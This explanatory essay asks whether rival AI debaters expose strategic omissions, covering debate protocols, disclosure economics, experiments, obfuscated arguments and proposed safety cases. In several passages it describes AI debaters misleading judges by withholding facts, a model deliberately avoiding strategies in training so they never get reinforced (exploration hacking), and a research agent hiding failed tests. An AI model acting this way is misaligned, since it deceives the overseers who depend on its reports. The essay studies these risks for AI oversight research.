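# Do opposing AI debaters reliably expose strategic omissions?

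## How an AI debate works and what counts as a strategic omission

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI debaters make statements to a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems. Researchers have since tried it with human debaters and with language models.

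Debate addresses a problem in how language models are ordinarily trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This works while people can tell good answers from bad ones. When they cannot, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, training pushes the model towards answers that merely sound truthful. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much help a person needs with them. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as picking up a block. They may be unable to demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still recognise when one is done well. In the hardest tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to find. Another AI system could point out such a flaw, but its objection may also be flawed,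 and so may the reply. Debate lets two systems continue this exchange until a person can decide.

### The rules of the game

In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries only to raise its own probability of winning. The judge also needs instructions, and Irving and colleagues suggest wording such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

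In their example, the debaters are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the judge swings back. Each swing comes from a fact that the previous speaker left out. The debaters follow one line of argument to a point the judge can settle, rather than listing everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches, the season or Hawaii. Even an honest debater has to be selective, because the debate has a budget, a limit on turns and words.

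The judge's verdict serves mainly as a training signal. Once training is over, the system can answer without a debate. When a debater wins by leaving something out, it misleads the judge, and the reward also makes it more likely to do the same again.

Newer versions change the debaters' roles but keep their interests opposed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) have one player write a solution to a mathematics problem while the other argues that it is wrong. They then sample a weaker AI judge's vote eight times. The solver's reward is its share of the votes, *r*, and the opponent's is 1 − *r*, so if the solver wins six of the eight votes, it receives 0.75 and the opponent receives 0.25. The rewards add up to one rather than zero, but this does not change the game's equilibria (the pairs of strategies in which neither player can gain by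 changing only its own strategy).

The 2018 proposal's case for debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Omission complicates that claim because a debater can mislead by leaving out information, without saying anything false.

### Defining a strategic omission

A debater makes a strategic omission when it leaves out a relevant fact it knows because hearing that fact would shift the judge's view against the debater. For example, in a debate on whether a bridge is safe, one debater argues that it is and truthfully says that the bridge passed its last inspection. The debater has the inspection report, which shows that the inspectors did not examine the cables, but doesn't mention this.

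Some illustrative numbers show how much the omission can affect the judge's belief. Suppose the judge starts at 50% confidence that the bridge is safe and assumes that an inspection passes 90% of safe bridges and 10% of unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, a pass should raise the judge's confidence to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. Suppose also that half of all unsafe bridges are unsafe because of their cables alone. An inspection that ignores cables passes 90% of those and 10% of the other unsafe bridges, which is half of all unsafe bridges. A judge who knows that the inspection ignored cables should therefore reach only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%.

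| What the judge has heard | Judge's probability that the bridge is safe |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The bridge passed its last inspection | 90% |
| It passed, and the inspection did not cover the cables | 64% |

The pass is real evidence even after the correction. The omission adds 26 points that the evidence does not support.

The debater would have lied if it had claimed that the inspectors checked the cables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, under which a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Lies of omission are not lies under this definition, though some writers count withholding information with intent to deceive as lying. A person can deceive without making a statement they believe to be false, either by staying silent or by saying something true that invites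 a false conclusion. In one of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but does not mention that she had a date with him the night before.

Irving and colleagues built a game in which two AI players saw a handwritten digit, claimed different labels for it, and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could not see the image. The players could not falsify pixels, so the dishonest one could mislead the judge only through its choice of which to reveal. With six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time; with six pixels chosen by the opposing players, the honest player won 88.9% of games. The dishonest player's wins clustered on certain digits, such as a 5 that the judge took for an 8. The likely cause was a rule that let players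 reveal only inked pixels, which kept the honest player from disproving the 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a similar disadvantage in its formal model. For some questions, the honest debater has to reveal every feature in a set, while the debater for the false answer need only avoid revealing them.

If the debater never had the full inspection report, its omission can leave the judge at the same 90%, but the omission isn't strategic. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) draws this distinction by defining deception in language models as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts so as to sustain a belief that the model itself considers false. "Deliberate" needs an operational definition when the speaker is a machine. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask for evidence that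 the model has an objective, represents misleading the listener as a way to advance it, and selects its outputs on that basis. Experimenters can partly establish that the debater knew a fact by giving it a document that contains the fact, but their harder task is to establish why it left the fact out. Shi and colleagues list several approaches, including changing the incentive to see whether the behaviour changes and reading the model's written reasoning.

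Any statement leaves out nearly everything, so the definition also needs a test of relevance, which securities law has had to develop. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered a company that stored high-sulphur fuel oil but did not mention a coming international cap on sulphur in its offering documents. The Court distinguished pure omissions, where a speaker says nothing, from half-truths, which are true as far as they go but lack a critical qualification. It held that the rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A note by the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) describes an older case that closely resembles the bridge example, in which a seller of land disclosed two planned roads but not a third that might cut the plot in half.

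The bridge debater's statement is a half-truth in this sense. Strategic omission is a wider category, since a debater who never mentioned the inspection could still be hiding the state of the cables. An omission matters in a debate if the missing fact would move the judge against the speaker. Leaving out that the inspectors came on a Tuesday doesn't matter, because the judge would stay at 90% after learning it.

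Omission is hard to test for because it depends on what someone should have said. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for deceptive output from language models and found that all test for fabrication but only 18% test for omission.

### How the missing fact can reach the judge

The rival may expose the omission, which means stating the missing fact and saying either that it was left out or why it matters. For example, it might say, "My opponent relies on an inspection that never looked at the cables, and the cables hold the bridge up." The judge then learns both the fact and which claim it undercuts.

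The fact may also come out in the opposing case, meaning the rival's own arguments for its answer. Suppose the rival opens by arguing that the bridge is unsafe because it is sixty years old, carries twice the traffic its designers expected, and has cables that the last inspection did not cover. The rival has not responded to what the other side said about the inspection, so the judge has to notice that the point about the cables weakens it, and may not.

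The rules of a debate can favour one route over the other. Michael and colleagues had both debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's, so a fact that one debater omitted could appear in the openings only as part of the other's case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, staged six-turn debates about detective stories in which each side opened with facts favourable to its own suspect. The last two turns allowed rebuttal but no new evidence, so a clue that neither side had mentioned by the fourth turn could not reach the judge by either route.

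If judges reach correct beliefs mainly by hearing the opposing case, their success is weak evidence of whether debaters catch each other's omissions. It would show that two partial accounts give the judge more information than one, but the judge could also get that benefit from two advocates who never heard each other.

### Consultancy, hidden passages, critics and self-play

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it but hears no opposing AI. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced, the assigned answer is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

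In a hidden-passage debate, the debaters can read a text that the judge sees only through their quotations. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories and marked verbatim quotes as certified, so a debater could withhold a sentence but not forge one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from giving the judge evidence rather than from better checking.

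A critic is a debater assigned to argue that another debater's solution is wrong, as in the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues. Elasky and colleagues also let the critic agree with the solution. On their code and logic problems, most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, and later rebuttals added no measurable benefit. Their judges could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the result may not hold when only the debaters can see some of the facts.

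Self-play means training a model against copies of itself. Irving and colleagues favoured it because the two sides stay matched in strength and each faces a harder opponent as the other improves. Kenton and colleagues train one model in both roles with different prompts, and hide each debater's private reasoning from the other.

### What "reliably" means

A rival could mention the cables if it knows about them and has a turn left. It is harder to tell how often, across all debates with a misleading strategic omission, the judge ends up believing roughly what the full facts support. For that to happen, the rival has to know the omitted fact, have room to state it and stand to gain by stating it, and the judge has to give it due weight. If each of these four conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the omission would be corrected in only about 66% of debates.

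The last condition matters because, as Liu and colleagues argue, exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognizes it. Their experiment gives grounds for concern. When they rewrote one side's speeches to play on biases such as a liking for jargon or length, the verdicts of 369 participants shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. In the bridge debate, a judge who hears about the cables and goes from 90% to 85% has moved only about a fifth of the way to 64%, while one who drops to 30% has overshot to another unsupported belief.

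Verdicts alone don't show most of this, because a judge who is 64% confident that the bridge is safe finds for the same debater as a judge who is 90% confident. Michael and colleagues avoided the problem by asking judges for a probability every round. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded people's answers and confidence before and after debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, a change that was not statistically significant. These figures combine every way a debate can inform or mislead, so they don't measure omissions separately.

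The closest indication in this early work comes from the errors Michael and colleagues examined. Their human judges were right in 84% of debates, against 74% of consultancies. In 46% of the debates they misjudged, the debater defending the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, despite having access to the whole story.

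## The case that a rival debater will expose a misleading omission

Irving and colleagues say that experiments have to test their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in each setting. If it holds, they hope that in every equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can, each looking for details the other missed. Supporters can extend the claim to omissions. A misleading omission looks, if anything, easier to repair than a lie, since the rival only has to supply the missing fact rather than prove that a statement was false.

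### Why the rival wants the fact said

In the holiday debate, Bob's case for Bali works only while the traveller isn't thinking about the passport. Alice is losing, so she has a strong reason to bring it up. Since a further fact may change the traveller's mind again, Irving and colleagues let the debate continue, even after the traveller feels sure, until one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the outcome.

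Skilled debaters would look ahead. If Bob expected the passport objection and had no reply to it, he would not offer Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Alice has to open with the best one, because Bob would otherwise win by naming a better one. The threat of exposure would often deter misleading omissions, so a debate between two excellent debaters might contain few exposures. Michael and colleagues suggest that, with strong enough debaters, a judge could treat the lack of a refutation as proof of a position. Their human debaters had not reached that standard and sometimes misread the story.

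The zero-sum rule gives the rival an incentive to expose a strategic omission. Suppose each debater's payoff is the probability the judge gives to its answer, currently 0.8 for the speaker and 0.2 for the rival. The speaker has left out a fact that would lower its own payoff to 0.4. If the rival states that fact, the rival's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.6. More generally, if the payoffs are *p* and 1 − *p*, a fact that changes the speaker's payoff by *d* changes the rival's by −*d*. A strategic omission by definition leaves out a fact that would hurt the speaker, so the rival gains by stating it. Consultancy has no rival with this incentive.

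Only the shift that remains after the speaker's best reply counts. If Bob's reply about the expedited passport service brings the judge back to 0.8, Alice has gained nothing by mentioning the passport. But Bob's silence about it had not misled the judge either, because the judge is still at 0.8 after considering both facts.

Irving and colleagues add two features that help the debater who exposes an omission. First, that debater needs to show only one flaw in the other side's case, even if the other side gave several arguments, whereas in competitive debating between people, a team loses credit for any argument it fails to answer. Second, the judge can be told to punish a statement once the rival has shown that it misleads, even if the debate leaves the original question unanswered. In the bridge debate, even after hearing about the cables, a judge who simply picks the likelier answer still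 finds for the debater who hid them. That debater could lose if the judge were told to punish misleading behaviour.

### The same argument in economics

The economics paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In its model the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but cannot falsify it. Competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill. This is encouraging for AI debate, where the judge knows less than either debater.

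*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates the condition behind the result. If at least one party wants the truth known, whatever the truth is, then full revelation is the only equilibrium. When two debaters have directly opposed interests, any error in the judge's belief that affects the payoffs hurts one of them. That debater would do better if the judge knew the truth, and it can prove the truth, so it would change its strategy to correct the error.

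Gentzkow and Kamenica also give an example in which competition has the opposite effect. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given consumer, and each decides whether to let consumers find out if its drug works for them. Half the consumers always buy the drug that looks better. The other half buy only if the chance of a drug working well for them is above 50%.

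| Choice | Company A's share of consumers | Company B's share of consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither discloses | 25% | 25% |
| Only A discloses | 20% | 40% |
| Both disclose | 34% | 34% |

Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so neither discloses and consumers learn nothing. But if each company can also disclose how well its competitor's drug works, each wants to publish the other's results, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium.

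AI debate is closer to the second version if each debater can see and discuss the weak points in the other's case. In a hidden-passage debate, for instance, both sides can quote from anywhere in the text. Unlike debaters, the companies also have only partly opposed interests, since their combined sales rise from 50% to 68% of consumers when both disclose. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competing parties are certain to reveal no less than they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences, only if each party could produce alone as much information as all of them could together.

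### A judge who reads silence as bad news

Even without the rival's help, a judge can sometimes work out that a debater is hiding something. Economists call the argument for this "unravelling". Sheth (2019) tested it with a simple game in *Disclosure of information under competition*. A sender privately receives a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either reveals it truthfully or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when the guess is closer to the actual number.

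Suppose the receiver first treats silence as uninformative and guesses 3, the average. Senders with a 4 or a 5 would then do better to reveal their numbers. Once they do, silence means 1, 2 or 3, and the receiver's best guess falls to 2. Senders with a 3 now want to reveal as well, so the guess falls to 1.5, and then senders with a 2 reveal too. Only a sender with a 1 has no reason to speak, and the receiver should take silence to mean 1.

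In the bridge debate, a judge who knows that inspection reports list the parts examined might ask why the debater quoted the pass but not the list, and infer that the list wouldn't have helped the debater's case. This inference depends on the judge knowing that such a list exists. The traveller who has forgotten about the passport can't infer anything from Bob's failure to mention it. A rival fills that gap by raising facts the judge would not have thought to ask about. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in some settings, opposed interests don't remove the need for a skilled decision-maker, and good decisions require both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

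Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is in front of a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing it. If he doesn't, the judge can take his silence as an admission that Alice is right. One pixel therefore lets the judge trust many statements about pixels that nobody reveals. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal play, but left formal experiments to future work.

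The judge can also choose rules that reveal when a debater is short of evidence. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage rises have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past cases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but the politician has time to check only four examples from each. Both economists can easily produce four while leaving out every case on the other side, so the politician can't tell from the examples alone which side has more support.

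The proposed solution is to reward something that is easier to do with more cases to choose from, such as citing countries with seven letters in their names. In a more systematic version, every possible set of four cases is ranked at random and the ranking is announced in advance. The politician then picks whichever economist submits the higher-ranked set. The first economist has 35,960 possible sets and the second has 70, so the first would hold the top-ranked set about 99.8% of the time. The politician learns about the omitted cases indirectly, from how much choice each economist had, so neither economist has to mention the cases the other left out.

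### What the argument takes for granted

Together, the zero-sum calculation and the economic results rely on more than opposed interests. The bridge debate shows what each premise requires.

| Premise | What it requires in the bridge debate |
|---|---|
| The rival knows the fact and sees why it matters | It has read that the inspectors did not examine the cables, and it connects this to the claim that the bridge passed |
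| The rival can talk about the other side's case | The rules let it discuss the inspection as well as its own arguments |
| The judge can check the fact | The judge can see the relevant page, so the speaker can't simply deny it |
| The fact fits the budget | The rival has a turn left after hearing about the inspection, and enough words to explain the problem |
| Stating the fact costs nothing | The rival does not have to drop a better argument or reveal something that hurts its own case |
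| The debaters' interests are directly opposed | Neither has a reason outside the debate to keep the judge ignorant |
| The reward follows the judge's belief | The rival gains something when the judge goes from 90% to 64% |
| The judge gives the fact its proper weight | The judge ends up near 64%, however much other material the speaker adds |
| Both debaters play close to their best | The rival takes the opportunity, and the speaker expects it to |

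Some of these premises are explicit assumptions in the economic models. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that information is free to provide, that no party can drown out another with useless messages, and that the parties move at the same time. When parties take turns, one may withhold a helpful fact because raising it would provoke further disclosures that hurt its case. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that adding senders can leave the receiver worse off when disclosure is costly. On the budget, Irving and colleagues prove that short debates can in principle settle very large questions, but their proofs assume optimal play.

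### Laboratory studies of competing senders

Experiments with people provide some evidence that competition increases disclosure. Sheth had 173 participants at the University of Nottingham play the number game for 30 rounds, without feedback between rounds. Some receivers faced one sender. Others faced two, each with their own number, and said which sender they preferred. The preferred sender had a 75% chance of being the one paid for that round.

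| Sender's number | Disclosure rate with one sender | Disclosure rate with two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Competition had its clearest effect when senders had one of the middle numbers to hide. Overall, senders withheld 42% of numbers when alone and 35% when competing, while full unravelling would leave at most the 1s hidden, or about 20%. Receivers earned more with two senders because they had to guess less often, not because they had become better at interpreting silence.

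Sheth's senders could reveal only their own numbers, so none could expose a competitor. They disclosed more because receivers could favour someone else. The study is therefore evidence that competition discourages withholding, which is only part of the case for debate.

Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, came closer to the structure of a debate. They had 197 students at the University of Arizona play a game in which a receiver guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a box of three red and seven blue. A sender, who earned money only if the receiver guessed red, chose to give the receiver an accurate detector, no detector, or a biased one that signalled red for every red ball and 20% of blue balls. The biased detector signals red 44% of the time, although only 30% of the balls are red. Since 68% of its red signals are correct, a receiver who knows about the bias should still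 follow them. Senders playing alone chose the biased detector 66% of the time.

In the other version of the game, a second sender earned money only if the receiver guessed blue. This sender saw the first sender's detector and signal, then chose an accurate detector, one with the opposite bias, or no detector. In theory, the first sender should now choose the accurate detector, because a well-chosen reply to the biased one reduces the first sender's expected earnings from 60 units to 48.

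Receivers guessed correctly 93% of the time with two senders, up from 86% with one. Wu and Ye calculated that a receiver who made perfect use of the signals would be right 95.6% of the time, up from 87.9%. But the first sender still chose the biased detector more often than any other, though its use fell by 18 percentage points. About 73% of the improvement in the signals came from the second sender's own information, and only 27% from the first sender becoming more informative.

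The first senders had little reason to change, because in practice they earned about as much from the biased detector as from the accurate one. When a biased detector signalled red, the second sender provided no information 14% of the time, and receivers sometimes ignored a good reply. The threat of a reply therefore deterred the first senders much less than the theory predicted. The second sender also gave the receiver another signal instead of pointing out a fact that the first sender had hidden, which is closer to presenting an opposing case than to exposing an omission. The first sender did not know the colour of the ball when choosing a detector, and the second knew it only when the first sender's signal had already revealed it to the receiver. The study therefore does not test whether people withhold facts that the receiver lacks.

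### The first machine test

The digit game that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018 was an early test of pure selection, since neither player could falsify a pixel. The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained to recognise digits from random inked pixels and then left unchanged. The players chose each pixel by running 10,000 simulated continuations of the game with full access to the judge, rather than by learning from experience. The experiment's design therefore satisfied two of the hardest premises, that both players could see the whole image and that they could work out how the judge would respond to a given pixel.

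The best-known results come from games in which the liar had to commit to a false label before anyone revealed a pixel. The experiments also included a version without that commitment, in which the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins, no commitment | Honest player's wins, liar committed to a label |
|---|---|---|---|
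| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

If the liar didn't have to commit to a label, it could change its story as the game went on. When the honest player showed a pixel that ruled out a 3, the liar could push the judge towards an 8 instead. Once the liar had committed, the honest player had only one false label to disprove and could pick its pixels accordingly. Likewise, in ordinary argument, a rival can choose the right omitted fact to reveal only if it knows what conclusion the speaker wants the judge to draw.

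The figures without a commitment are also the fairer comparison with random pixels, because in both cases the judge chose among all ten digits. With a commitment, the judge compared only the two labels the players had claimed. Without one, having opposed players choose the pixels raised accuracy over random pixels by 15 percentage points with six pixels, about half of the headline gain, and by 11.5 points with four.

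The honest player also did better when it moved second. In the six-pixel game without a commitment, it won 81.5% of games when the liar went first and 67.4% when the honest player did. The commitment narrowed this difference to three percentage points, 90.4% against 87.4%.

Even with a commitment, the liar could find a winning label for about one image in nine. Its successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, because it could often pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. A handwritten 8 has ink in most of the places where a 5 does, plus a few more, so the inked pixels of the 5 do little to rule out an 8. Irving and colleagues thought the ban on revealing blank pixels probably explained the pattern. If so, these lies succeeded because the rival could see the missing fact but wasn't allowed to reveal it.

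Irving and colleagues used images in this early debate experiment because the language models of the time were too weak to hold an open-ended argument. The experiment showed that evidence chosen by two opponents can inform a judge better than evidence chosen at random, provided both sides search well and the evidence is genuine. In a debate, language models also have to notice a missing fact, put it into words and persuade a judge who may misunderstand it.

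### How reliable exposure has to be

A safety argument doesn't need every debate to end with the right verdict. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

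- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other way of playing.
- In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps that share from rising above a set limit.
- The setting is one in which errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

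The last claim determines how reliable debate has to be. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and gets 1% of them wrong, those 100 wrong actions may be tolerable if serious harm would take thousands of coordinated bad actions, but not if it would take five. A rival can therefore miss some omissions, as long as the number of misleading answers that get through stays tolerable. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by human judges to average out over training, but a system could learn to exploit an omission that judges regularly fail to notice.

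Theoretical work on debate has looked for rules that guarantee correct or honest answers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a set of rules as successful if, in every equilibrium, the answering AI answers almost all questions correctly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents rules with a stronger guarantee. Under them, honesty is a dominant strategy on each question, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. The earlier rules guaranteed only that each dishonest strategy had some winning reply, which might depend on that strategy in a complicated way. The rival must still find that reply, just as it may have trouble finding the fact that would expose an omission.

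Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch can yet support a strong safety argument. One gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy during training so that training never reinforces it. Their example is a debater that withholds good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. The zero-sum reward would still favour exposure, but the debater would never earn that reward, so it would not learn to expose omissions. Buhl and colleagues have early ideas for detecting this but no reliable method.

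Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debates might also miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. In their plan, the agent produces something like a research paper, and debaters argue over questions such as whether it contains untrue claims. A paper that reports three successful tests of a safety method and omits five failures could pass that check. Buhl and colleagues expect debates over the agent's individual steps while it prepares the paper to reduce the risk somewhat, but think developers may need other methods to catch errors that look harmless individually but add up to real harm.

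## The case that a rival may not know the fact or may have no reason to raise it

To correct a misleading omission, a rival has to know the missing fact, find room for it, choose to raise it, and get the judge to credit it. If each of these four steps succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the rival corrects about 66% of omissions, even if the steps depend on one another. To correct 95%, the rival would have to succeed at each step about 98.7% of the time. If rivals know the missing fact in only half of cases, they can correct at most half of omissions, however well they do at the other steps.

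The sceptical case begins with what the rival knows and what it stands to gain.

### Gaps that both debaters share

In self-play, the rival is a copy of the speaker. If the model has never learned that old bridges can fail at the cables, neither copy will ask whether the inspectors looked at the cables, and the judge's estimate will stay at 90% instead of falling to 64%.

A copy of the speaker is more useful as a rival when the speaker is deliberately withholding a fact. If the speaker knows the fact from its training, or from a document that both debaters can read, the rival probably knows it too. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debate experiments with people at OpenAI in late 2019. In one theoretical argument, they assume that each of two copies knows everything the other knows. Their rules let the judge accept any claim that both debaters agree on. This works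 if at least one debater is honest and well informed. If both lack the same knowledge, their agreement only makes the judge more confident in the mistake.

Developers could use two different models instead, but different models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated. The typical correlation between human forecasters' errors is 0.1 to 0.3. The models' figure barely changed when the study left out questions whose answers they might have seen in training.

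Suppose each debater overlooks a certain kind of fact 20% of the time. If their lapses were independent, the rival would overlook 20% of the facts the speaker overlooked. With a correlation of 0.77 between their lapses, the rival would overlook about 82% of them.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were individually accurate, or if they shared a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

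These studies compared answers, though, while a debater has to find fault with someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output, even when they can correct the same errors from an outside source. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across the models tested and was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A rival copy reads the speaker's argument as someone else's, so it may catch mistakes that the speaker would leave uncorrected.

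A rival can expose an omission only if it knows the omitted fact. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) argues formally that debaters' messages help an ideal judge only if they add information, so the cases to examine are those where the two models differ. In the code and logic debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than just summarising them.

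### Flaws that neither debater can locate

A rival may know that the speaker's conclusion is false and still be unable to show why. Barnes and colleagues describe debates that were mostly about physics puzzles that confused the judges. One puzzle concerned water squirting from two pipes. The researcher who played both sides believed that, without friction, the water would go equally far from each pipe, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. When she argued the honest side, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't identify the step that failed. Under the rules at the time, judges assumed that an argument was correct if the rival couldn't point to a flaw.

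Researchers call the general version the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* credits Barnes with pointing it out in 2020. The problem arises when one debater breaks a false claim into many plausible parts. At least one part is false, but neither debater can tell which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from number theory. A quick test can show that a very large number has factors without finding any of them. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has none, then divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range is empty. Both debaters know from the test that at least one of these claims is false. The rival would have to find a factor to say which one, and for some numbers no known method can do that in a practical amount of time.

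A rival that doesn't know where a flaw is will rarely find it by guessing. If the flaw is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 steps, and the rival narrows them down by choosing half at random each time, it has to guess right ten times in a row, a chance of 1 in 1,024. The rival can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest rival can say the same about a long honest argument. A judge who can't follow either argument has little basis for telling the flawed one from the honest one.

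Here the speaker omits that it has good reason to believe its own conclusion is false. The rival knows this and can say so, but it has no specific fact for the judge to check. Supporters of debate accept that this is a serious gap. Buhl and colleagues list a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs.

### Winning without finding the flaw

One response is to give the rival an easier task. In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, divides its claim into sub-claims, and its rival, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and a human judges the last one. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimate was, provided it named the right direction.

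Suppose the prover hides one false sub-claim among ten and neither debater can tell which it is. The estimator gives each sub-claim a 10% chance of being false. The one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to at most one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw, even if the estimator never finds it.

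The proof in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* requires an honest prover to have a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts, and to be able to answer every sub-question it raises. The protection against a dishonest prover holds only on average across questions, so some false claims may be accepted. The estimator may also need more computing power than the prover. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each step. That factor is 32,768 for five sub-claims and more than a billion for ten, so the prover has to divide its claim into only a few parts at a time. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

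*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaces the probabilities with random checks, and its guarantee covers each individual question. In its example, an AI claims that most published papers support a statistical assumption, and puts the share at two-thirds. If most papers don't support it, the AI must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all papers, which is at least a quarter of those it listed as supportive. A rival who checks one of the listed papers at random therefore has at least a 25% chance of finding a false claim, and 11 independent checks raise that to about 96%.

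If the AI had claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one would overturn the majority, and the rival would have to check all 50. The rules let the rival skip that check and show that the claim is too sensitive to small errors. The AI then loses even if the claim is true.

The number of debates needed rises quickly when sub-claims have sub-claims of their own. With a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, each debate is guaranteed only a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and the judge might need 191 debates to catch it with 95% probability. The paper proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query human judgement as a black box.

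Safety claims are often sensitive in this way. For example, "Every one of the bridge's 40 critical parts is sound" is false if even one part is unsound. Under these rules, the judge must either reject such claims, including true ones, or accept a guarantee of only a 1 in 40 chance of catching a false one at each level.

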